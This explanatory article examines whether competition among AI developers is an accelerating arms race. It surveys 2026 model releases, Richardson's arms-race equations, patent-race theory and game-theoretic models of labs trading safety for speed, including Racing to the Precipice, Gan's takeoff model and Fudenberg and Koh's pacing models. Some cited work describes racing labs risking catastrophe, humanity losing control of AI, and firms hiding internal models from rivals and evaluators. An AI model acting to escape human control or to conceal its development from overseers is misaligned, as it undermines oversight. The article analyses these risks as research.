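# Is competition between AI developers an arms race that keeps speeding up?

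## What the arms-race claim says

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). Commentators often call this competition an arms race. The term comes from military history, where rival states build up their forces because each sees the other doing the same. People who apply it to AI usually also predict that the technology will change faster and faster because developers hurry when their rivals do.

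The first week of September 2026 is a fair example of what people mean by an AI arms race. On Tuesday Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On Wednesday Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and announced that it had more or less caught up with the biggest labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Google released a new model the same day, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* documentation. On Thursday OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president spoke of a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). CNBC's *'Model fatigue' sets in* described the labs as racing to release new versions.

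It is hard to tell from the release dates whether the companies were reacting to one another. CNBC quoted Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, who thought the timing was no coincidence. It also quoted Noah Faro of the start-up Farsight, who said developers can guess at a rival's plans by watching how much cloud computing capacity is available. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that everyone was iterating faster partly because people had come back from their summer holidays. Holidays would produce a cluster of releases even if the companies ignored one another. All three remarks appear in a Chinese summary of CNBC's report, IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026).

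The models also took longer than a week to make. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of research, so OpenAI cannot have built Astra in response to anything that appeared on Tuesday, though it could have chosen the release date and price in response. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI would charge $10 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charges for Fable 5 and 5.1. Later that month the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other, as Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* Matching a competitor's price or release date is a kind of reaction, but it doesn't necessarily make the next model arrive sooner.

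Google's entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was modest. Google built it on the previous version, Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card, 2026). It was the company's fourth small "Flash" model in 106 days, and the flagship had still not appeared (Shao, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026).

There were signs of restraint, too. Two weeks before, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, with Anthropic and OpenAI both holding models back at one time or another. Some of September's crowding may therefore have been a backlog clearing, although that is a guess. And on the Sunday after Astra's release OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged the industry to slow research and deployment voluntarily, as 葉 (2026) reported in *AI發展是否走到轉捩點？*

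### When a competition counts as an arms race

Colin Gray, a strategist, gave a widely used definition of an arms race in his 1971 article *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, setting four conditions. There must be at least two parties, aware of their antagonism. Each must shape its armed forces with attention to how they would fare in fighting or deterring the others. The parties must compete in the quantity of their forces, the quality, or both. That quantity or quality must be rising rapidly.

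In an arms race, unlike ordinary upkeep, military forces grow rapidly, and each side pays attention to what its opponent is doing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this reciprocal competition with "parallel modernization", in which two countries both happen to be modernising. The political scientist Huntington (1987) describes the military preparations of two states in an arms race as "intimately and directly interrelated".

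Gray later grew wary of the term. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union each treated the other as its main adversary, followed the other's weapons programmes closely and kept track of its relative position. But he denied that these facts alone made an arms race, and suggested that the concept might be "mainly metaphor". A few pages later he wrote that there could be no question that an arms race existed, which suggests that the term is hard to define.

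He thought Soviet defence efforts followed the overall level of American effort much more than any individual American weapon. If AI developers behave similarly, their reactions to rivals will show up in budgets and hiring plans rather than in a busy week of releases.

When applied to companies, the term "arms race" means that rivals rapidly build up their strength, each largely in response to what the others do or what it expects them to do. For an AI developer, strength would be the capability of its models and the money, staff and chips behind them. "Innovation race" is a looser term for competition to develop or sell a technology first, as when two drug companies want the same patent. It requires neither hostility nor weapons.

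### Response, speed and acceleration

The phrase "AI arms race" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that developers act as they do because rivals act, or because they expect rivals to. The second is that these responses make development faster than it would otherwise be. The third is that the rate of progress keeps rising.

A company can respond to a rival without making faster progress overall. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell software for transcribing speech. Alder plans to launch a new version on 20 March, hears that Birch will launch on the 5th, and rushes its own out on the 6th. But the engineers who worked weekends in February take time off in April, and the next version slips by two weeks. By December, Alder's software makes as many mistakes as it would have made without Birch.

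Suppose Alder's owners double its engineering budget because they fear competition from Birch. Alder then halves its error rate twice a year, instead of once a year as it would have done alone. Rivalry has made development faster, but if Alder stays at two halvings a year, its progress does not accelerate after the initial jump. For progress to keep accelerating, each company's budget increase would have to provoke another by its rival, and the extra money would have to keep making development faster.

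Development can also speed up without a rival. For example, Birch could go bankrupt, and Alder's product could become good enough to help its engineers write the next one. The next halving would then take five months, the one after that four, and the one after that three.

Something like this could be happening in AI. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from releasing a major model every 73 days in 2023 to every 18 days in 2026, and attributed the faster pace to AI doing a growing share of AI research. A reader could not tell from the shrinking intervals alone whether the cause was this or an arms race.

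The dispute is therefore about the rivalry effect, which is the part of a developer's speed that would disappear if its competitors did not exist or slowed down equally. For Alder, the effect is one halving a year, or half its total speed. This can be calculated because the example stipulates what Alder would have done alone. There is no record of what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done alone, so the effect has to be estimated from a model, from other industries, or from times when a competitor had a setback.

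Rivalry could even slow developers down. Faro told CNBC that developers compete for large blocks of computing power from a few suppliers. A company that is outbid may train its next model later than it would have without rivals.

### Fast progress and accelerating progress

Progress can be extremely fast without accelerating. The table shows three invented quantities that each start at 10 and reach 20 after a year.

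| Year | Steady growth | Exponential growth | Faster-than-exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 640 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 10,240 |

The quantity gains 10 every year under steady growth and doubles every year under exponential growth. In the right-hand column, it doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth.

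The simplest way to tell these patterns apart is by doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. With exponential growth it stays constant, here at twelve months. In the right-hand column it shrinks from twelve months to six, then four, then three. With steady growth it lengthens, so going from 10 to 20 takes one year and going from 20 to 40 takes two.

In symbols, a quantity *Q* that starts at *Q*₀ and grows exponentially with doubling time *d* follows

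*Q*(*t*) = *Q*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

and taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into a straight line:

log₂ *Q*(*t*) = log₂ *Q*₀ + *t*/*d*

The slope of the line is 1/*d*, the number of doublings per unit of time. If *d* shrinks over time, the line bends upwards.

In what follows, a quantity that grows by doubling accelerates only if its doubling time falls. This is stricter than a physicist's definition, under which the exponential column also accelerates, since it adds 10 in the first year and 80 in the fourth. The difference causes a good deal of confusion. Two people can look at the same data and disagree about whether progress is accelerating because one plots the raw numbers and sees a steepening curve, while the other plots the logarithms and sees a straight line.

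Some indices of AI capability already work like logarithms, so they rise by the same number of points each year if the pace of progress does not change. On such a scale, acceleration means more points per year, and progress in the "steady" column may still be very fast.

Anyone who claims that AI competition is accelerating has to specify what is growing. The usual candidates involve frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. The companies that make them are called frontier developers. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

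A benchmark cannot measure further progress, whether steady or accelerating, once the best model gets nearly everything right. Willison noted that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that had come out only that March.

Another possible measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Unlike a benchmark, it measures what goes into a model rather than how well the model performs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute gains in capability to more compute, more data and better algorithms. A company might buy more compute because a rival is spending more, but also because chips are cheaper or investors are eager, so a rise in compute alone does not establish the cause.

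### Who asserts the claim and who denies it

Many of the people who say AI developers are in an arms race are worried about safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likens competition over AI to the Cold War build-up of nuclear weapons and argues that a destructive AI arms race benefits nobody. Grey and Segerie say race dynamics are one of the pressures that lead developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sees "significant analogies" between arms races and a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because in both a state must keep pace with its adversary or lose relative power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. Siegler, who writes about the technology business, says the companies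 are in a race, though they don't like to frame it that way in public.

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues instead that AI is a software tool and that making it is largely a business competition, best measured by revenue and market share. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* summarises the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that competition over AI fails the standard test for an arms race and looks more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm the others.

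The two camps are partly discussing different things. Scharre and *The Manhattan Trap* discuss states, while Siegler discusses companies, and how a government reacts to a foreign government is poor evidence of how OpenAI reacts to Anthropic. Lewis objects mostly to the military label. Even if he is right that AI is not a weapon, developers might still respond to one another, work faster as a result and keep accelerating, because companies seeking profit also watch their competitors.

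## Mathematical models of races

One way to estimate the rivalry effect is to write equations for how each competitor behaves, solve them, then solve them again with the competitors removed. The result applies to companies that behave as the equations assume, but most models of this kind contain no data that would help show whether real companies do.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces what later researchers made of them. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries, then

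d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each line is the rate at which one country's armaments grow. In the first line, the term *ky* means that the country builds faster the more arms its rival has. The term −*ax* slows the build-up as the country's own arsenal grows. Richardson called this fatigue, thinking of the expense of maintaining weapons a country already owns. The constant *g* is grievance, a push to arm that does not depend on either arsenal. A negative *g* represents goodwill. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for the second country.

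Suppose arms are measured in billions of dollars and time in years, and both countries have *k* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 30. If each starts with 40, each builds at a rate of 0.2 × 40 − 0.5 × 40 + 30 = 18 a year. The rate falls to 9 when each has 70, and to zero when each has 100. The build-up slows and stops even though each country responds to the other throughout.

If the two coefficients are swapped, so that *k* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, and the grievance is removed, each country builds at 12 a year when both are at 40, 24 a year at 80, and 48 a year at 160. This build-up has no stopping point. In general, the arms race grows without limit when *kl* is greater than *ab*, meaning that the responses outweigh the fatigue.

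With two equal countries and no grievance, the equations reduce to d*x*/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)*x*. That is exponential growth, and its doubling time is

*d* = ln 2 / (*k* − *a*) = 0.693 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 years

Neither *x* nor *t* appears in the formula, so the doubling time is the same in year twenty as in year one. Countries that start at different levels converge. If they start with 60 and 20, the weaker one arms quickly while the stronger one briefly disarms a little, but after five years both have about 180 and are doubling every 2.3 years. Mutual response can therefore produce very fast growth without shortening the doubling time. For the doubling time to fall, *k* would have to rise. A jump in *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut it to 1.2 years, where it would stay until *k* rose again.

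Adding rivals can make a stable situation unstable. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 0.5 and responds to each rival with a coefficient of 0.3. With two such countries, arms decline, since 0.3 − 0.5 is negative. With three, each responds to two rivals, and 0.6 − 0.5 is positive, so arms double every seven years. Adding a fourth country shortens the doubling time to less than two years. With either three or four countries, the doubling time stays constant.

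Richardson also tried a version in which a country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, with *K*(*y* − *x*) in place of *ky*. This version never produces a runaway arms race, however large *K* is, because countries that only want to catch up stop reacting once they are level. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, he thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur. It is harder to dismiss for AI developers, because a company that matches a rival's price or features is closing a gap. If developers did nothing else, their reactions would die out.

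Richardson did have some data on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which the lecture notes reproduce. The budgets totalled £199.2 million in 1909, £204.8 million in 1910, £214.9 million in 1911, £238.7 million in 1912 and £289.0 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients, added their equations together and plotted the yearly increase in total spending against the total itself. The four points fell almost on a straight line with a slope of 0.73 a year. The line reached zero increase at a total of about £195 million, which he took to be the spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset.

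Growth in those budgets appears to accelerate. The total rose by 3% in the first year, then by 5%, 11% and 21%. But the spending above £195 million roughly doubled each year, from £4.2 million to £9.8 million, £19.9 million, £43.7 million and £94.0 million. Steady exponential growth on top of a large fixed base looks like acceleration until it outgrows the base. Anyone who plots spending or staff numbers at an AI company could mistake steady growth for acceleration in the same way.

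It is also unclear whether the alliances were responding to each other. When Richardson added the equations together, only the difference *k* − *a* remained, and many pairs of numbers give 0.73. Perhaps *k* is zero and each budget feeds its own growth, for instance because arms manufacturers lobby for more orders. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975) solved the equations in full and found that the figures for 1907–1914 agreed with the arms-race model, but that a simpler "self-stimulation" model could also explain them. Smith adds that two countries may both be reacting to a third. In AI, a counterpart to self-stimulation is a company using its own models to build the next ones.

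Smith reports that surveys of later attempts to estimate the equations find limited evidence that they are stable. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. The constant doubling time follows from the form of the equations, and the data only modestly support the idea that countries follow them.

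Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that the countries in Richardson's model make no choices. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Companies presumably do think about their decisions, at least about the money involved, and economists have a separate family of models for such decisions.

### Races to invent something first

In a patent race, several firms try to make the same invention and the first to succeed takes the prize. Success depends partly on luck, but a firm that does more research has a higher chance rate, which is the probability of success per unit of time given that nobody has succeeded yet. A firm with a chance rate of 0.5 a year has about a 1% chance of success in any given week, and its average wait is 1/0.5 = 2 years.

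If four such labs work independently, their rates add up to 2 a year, and the average wait for the first success falls from two years to six months. Customers get the invention sooner, but each lab works at the same speed as it would alone, so the rivalry effect on its speed is zero. The extra three labs add little if all four pursue the same mistaken idea or wait for the same delayed chips, because their results are then no longer independent.

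Rivalry may also change how hard each lab tries, but models predict opposite effects depending on when firms pay for their research. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays in advance, and more rivals lead each firm to invest less. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply with nearly the same title, let firms pay as they go and found that more rivals lead each firm to invest more. A firm that pays in advance loses the whole sum if it loses the race, so each new rival makes a large investment less attractive. A firm that pays as it goes stops paying when somebody wins, so a new rival lowers its chance of the prize but also shortens the time for which it must pay.

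An example shows how large the difference is. Suppose a lab must quadruple its spending to double its chance rate, and nobody discounts the future. Suppose also that the prize is just large enough for two competing labs to each choose a rate of 0.5 a year. Two more labs then join.

| | Chance rate of each lab, per year | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.50 | 12 months |
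| Four labs, effort unchanged | 0.50 | 6.0 months |
| Four labs, paying in advance | 0.43 | 6.9 months |
| Four labs, paying as they go | 0.64 | 4.7 months |

In every row, the invention arrives sooner with four labs, mostly because there are more tries. AI developers pay in both ways, since they commit to data centres years ahead and also pay salaries and electricity bills every month. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether an extra competitor makes each of them work harder, and neither result is based on data. These models also end with a single invention, so they don't show whether the next one would come faster.

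### Falling behind

Real races have stages, and competitors can see who is ahead. In 1987 Christopher Harris and John Vickers published *Racing with Uncertainty*, a model in which two firms need several successes to win. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when the gap between them is small. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite this model among those in which firms respond to their rivals' progress and become discouraged when they fall behind.

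A competitor that is far behind tends to reduce its effort because catching up looks hopeless. This is called the discouragement effect. For example, if two equally quick labs each need one more breakthrough to win, each has a 50% chance, and making the next breakthrough raises that to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If the leader instead needs one breakthrough and the laggard needs three, the laggard must make the next three in a row, which has a probability of one in eight. Its next breakthrough would raise its chance of winning only from 12.5% to 25%, a quarter of the gain for the same research. If the laggard reduces its effort, the leader can do so too, since it has little to fear.

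In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors built a related theory to explain why, in their data on firms, innovation rose and then fell as competition intensified. In their theory, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Level firms innovate more when competition is fierce, because pulling ahead is the only way to escape a price war. A laggard innovates less when competition is fierce, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. The laggard in Harris and Vickers's model also holds back, but because it is unlikely to win.

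The curve comes from averaging over many industries. The rates in this table are invented.

| Competition | Yearly rate at which a firm pulls ahead in a level industry | Yearly rate at which a laggard catches up | Share of industries that are level | Innovations per industry per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Fierce | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.32 |

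Two evenly matched firms innovate four times as often under fierce competition as under weak competition. But one of them soon takes the lead and laggards rarely catch up, so most industries end up with one firm well ahead. If AI works the same way, competition should speed up innovation most among developers whose models are about equally good, and have little effect on those well behind or even slow them down. The theory doesn't specify how large a lead has to be before a laggard innovates less. In AI it may have to be very large, since a company can learn a good deal from a rival's published model.

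### Models in which developers gamble on safety

Much of the writing about AI races relies, often implicitly, on the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this model in order to criticize it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. In the model, two actors, usually states, each decide whether to race. Each gets 3 units of benefit if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Both are better off if neither races than if both do, but whatever the other chooses, each does better by racing.

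Only the order of those numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the order is wrong, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. The prisoner's dilemma is also an odd description of an arms race, because racing is the best move whatever the other side does. Neither side has any reason to react to the other, and each would keep racing even if its rival stopped.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team would mind another team's success, from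 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra risk *ε* in the case where it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

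or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. Information makes things worse. If both teams can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster with two teams and full enmity is 67%, because a leader with a close rival behind it takes more risks.

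This paper's model does not include dates, so it cannot show that competition speeds up AI, although people often cite it as evidence of that. The teams choose their level of safety, not their speed, and the equations do not determine when the winner finishes or when it would have finished alone. All the results follow from the model's assumptions rather than from data.

Some later games connect the two. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances by 1.0 a round if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not, so cutting corners makes it 50% faster but risks losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses what happens when companies must choose one policy and stick to it. If the maximum risk is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is that both companies are unsafe, and if it is above about 92%, the only stable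 outcome is that both are safe. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects of the other. Researchers have also watched people play such games, but they wrote the speed advantage into the rules rather than measuring it.

### How much faster do racing labs go?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that gives its answer in months. The model, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), covers a few labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety gets a fixed 5%. Each lab chooses only the share that goes to capability research, and keeps that share constant throughout the period.

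Capability runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and it advances according to

speed of progress = research productivity × √(research share × computing power)

In the model, a lab's pace grows with the square root of its computing power, so a lab needs four times the computing power to double its pace. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs decide. Research productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI systems help with the research.

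The labs compete for a commercial prize worth three times the value a lab would have without it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by about 1.08, so a full year multiplies them by 2.5. The labs also share a danger, because a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all of them. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and the pace of development, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also means more months with dangerous systems.

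Gan asks what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everybody, delay does not change anyone's odds of winning, so its only cost is that the money comes later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the labs as a group accept the month if it reduces the cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points (strictly, points of cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when small). A lab deciding for itself bears only a third of the risk it creates when there are three labs, and it also loses ground in the contest. With *N* labs, a discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity *κ* and a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's total value, its hurdle is

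*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and it makes racing labs much less willing to wait.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
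| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Racing labs finish in about a quarter of the time, but of these figures the model computes only the 69 months. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he calls them a scenario rather than estimates. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then worked back to the value of *κ* that would give them an incentive to do so.

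That figure depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance, the common rule sets the research share at 0.72%. By his formula for arrival dates, the takeoff period would then last about 48 months. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Gan's rivalry effect also depends on the assumption that delay adds to safety knowledge. If it added nothing, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule, and the gap between the two cases would disappear.

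The contest for the prize and the shared danger multiply each other's effects, so there is also no single right way to divide the gap in the probability of catastrophe between them. When Gan removes the contest and leaves the shared danger in place, 91% of the gap closes. When he first makes each lab bear all the risk it creates and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for 39% of the gap. With the lower danger, the two figures are 69% and 20%.

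In this model, large cuts in research effort cause much smaller delays. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22, because computing power keeps growing. Even a research share some 800 times smaller makes the period less than four times as long. If real development works similarly, rivalry could have a large effect on companies' spending but a much smaller one on when their models arrive.

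Progress accelerates in Gan's model because of growing computing power and the assumption that better AI models speed up research. Competition does not cause the acceleration, but it makes the whole episode happen earlier. Racing labs take about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 3 months to cover the rest. The same formula gives a similar pattern under the common rule, where the first half takes about 64 months and the second less than 5.

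Adding labs raises the hurdle from 5.0% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Arrival dates involve no luck in this model, so extra labs bring no benefit from independent tries, and the whole speed-up comes from extra effort. The speed-up also depends on Gan's baseline assumption that the industry's total risk at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each lab in a larger group bears less of the risk it creates. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, the incentive from the contest peaks at three labs and then declines, and more labs can mean less research by each. The model also leaves customers' payments out of the labs' goals, so labs give up nothing by neglecting customers, and the 95% research share is an artefact of this simplification.

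Labs in the model can race without reacting to each other. Near the baseline, a small slowdown by one lab draws no response from the others, because its effects on their incentives cancel out. They would respond by speeding up if the prize were smaller and by slowing down if it were larger. If one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals go only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit that a common rule would bring. Gan therefore expects a voluntary accord that leading companies signed in September 2026 to have little effect on speed, since it leaves each lab free to choose its pace.

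In Gan's model, open source slows the labs down, contrary to what many people would expect. If every lab publishes every finding about capability at once, no lab can get ahead, so there is no contest. Each lab's research also makes every lab's systems more dangerous, including its own, so each lab counts the full risk. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan calls this an ideal form. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

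Finally, each lab fixes its research share at the start, so it cannot lower that share if it falls behind or raise it if a rival catches up. Gan lists this among the model's limits.

### When rivals can hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can react at any moment by changing it. Safety research advances at a constant speed *v*, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own technology improves and shrinks at a lower rate *β* as its rival's technology improves.

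Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always go at full speed. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level advance together at the speed of safety research, and a leader may wait for a follower to catch up. What is stable depends on a measure of the disaster rate that the firms would face by racing:

- below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable
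- between (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *v*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable
- above (1 − *v*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not

One of their examples uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, which put the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.0. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In the same example, if its rival is determined to race, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing at full speed.

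In the middle range, two industries with the same technology and the same dangers could develop at different speeds because their firms expect different things of each other. Measuring the rivalry effect therefore requires knowing which pattern the firms are in. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and so makes pacing easier to sustain. Safer technology might tempt firms to hurry, but it also reduces the growth a firm gives up by keeping to the safe speed.

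All this assumes that each firm sees what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops something and when its rival finds out. A firm that breaks a tacit agreement can race unseen during that delay. With *v* = 0.5 and a delay of six months, it builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival responds, and it keeps that lead.

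At disaster rates in the middle range, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is short enough. If the same illustrative numbers, with a discount rate of 3, are all treated as yearly rates, and the disaster rate is constant once capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about seven months at a disaster rate of 0.9 and about one month at 0.6. When the disaster rate is above the middle range, pacing can be sustained whatever the delay, while below that range even a very short delay rules it out. Racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could help by shortening the delay.

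*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and *Racing to the Precipice* model different kinds of information, which is why their results seem to conflict. Information made the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and his colleagues, because each team decides once, and learning that a rival is close behind is a reason to take more risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms interact repeatedly, and each can punish the other only if it notices the other speeding up.

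An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart. The firms advance at a fixed speed and choose only when to stop, so the model is about how far competition carries a technology rather than how fast. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition carries the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not beyond a definite limit. These two bounds are equal, and competition takes the technology no further than a monopolist would, if the percentage gain in profit from a firm's own progress does not depend on how advanced its rival is.

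When detection is slow, in some outcomes neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust also matters because a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

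Neither paper by Fudenberg and Koh uses data on actual developers. Applying their models would require an estimate of the disaster rate, which is one of the most disputed numbers in the field, and some knowledge of how long AI companies can hide their progress from one another.

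## Evolutionary arms races and the analogy with AI firms

Biological theories of evolutionary arms races do not predict acceleration, although people who expect AI development to keep speeding up often appeal to evolution. They argue that competing companies push each other to advance AI ever more quickly, just as foxes and rabbits each evolve to run faster in response to the other. Companies also differ from animals in ways that could make a race between them either faster or slower.

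### Foxes, rabbits and cuckoos

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs described how an evolutionary arms race works. An adaptation in one lineage, such as sharper eyesight in a predator, changes which of its prey survive. The prey may then evolve a counter-adaptation, such as camouflage, which changes which predators eat well. If each lineage keeps adapting to the other, the result may be runaway escalation.

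Races of this kind can push evolution in a steady direction. A warming climate favours thinner fur, but the climate may cool again and reverse the trend. Rival species keep adapting, so the pressure from them is more consistent, according to a passage from the article quoted in *101 evolutionary arms races and life* (Wadhawan, 2013). A steady direction doesn't mean that evolution speeds up, though. If rabbits get 1% faster every thousand generations, their rate of improvement is constant.

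Dawkins and Krebs classify arms races as asymmetric or symmetric, and divide each kind into races between species and races within one. In an asymmetric race, the two sides try to do different things, as when a fox tries to catch a rabbit and the rabbit tries to escape. In a symmetric race, both sides try to do the same thing better.

| | Between species | Within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests, and those birds evolve ways to spot them | Queen and worker ants conflict over how much to invest in different offspring |
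| Symmetric | Probably unimportant, because competitors tend to diverge | Males evolve traits that help them compete with other males |

Rival AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to do much the same thing, so they belong in the bottom row of the table. Foxes and rabbits are a better comparison for hackers and the engineers who defend against them. Which column AI developers are in matters a good deal, because it affects whether they can compete less by specialising. Two species of bird that eat the same seeds can each specialise in a different size of seed, but two stags that want the same hinds can't reduce their competition this way.

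The article is best known for its life–dinner principle, that a rabbit runs for its life while a fox runs only for its dinner. A fox that loses a chase can still have cubs later, so slow foxes leave more descendants than slow rabbits. Selection for speed is therefore stronger on the rabbits, which may let them evolve faster. Similar reasoning may explain why many birds are good at detecting cuckoo eggs but bad at detecting cuckoo chicks. By the time the chick has hatched and pushed out the other eggs, the host has much less left to save.

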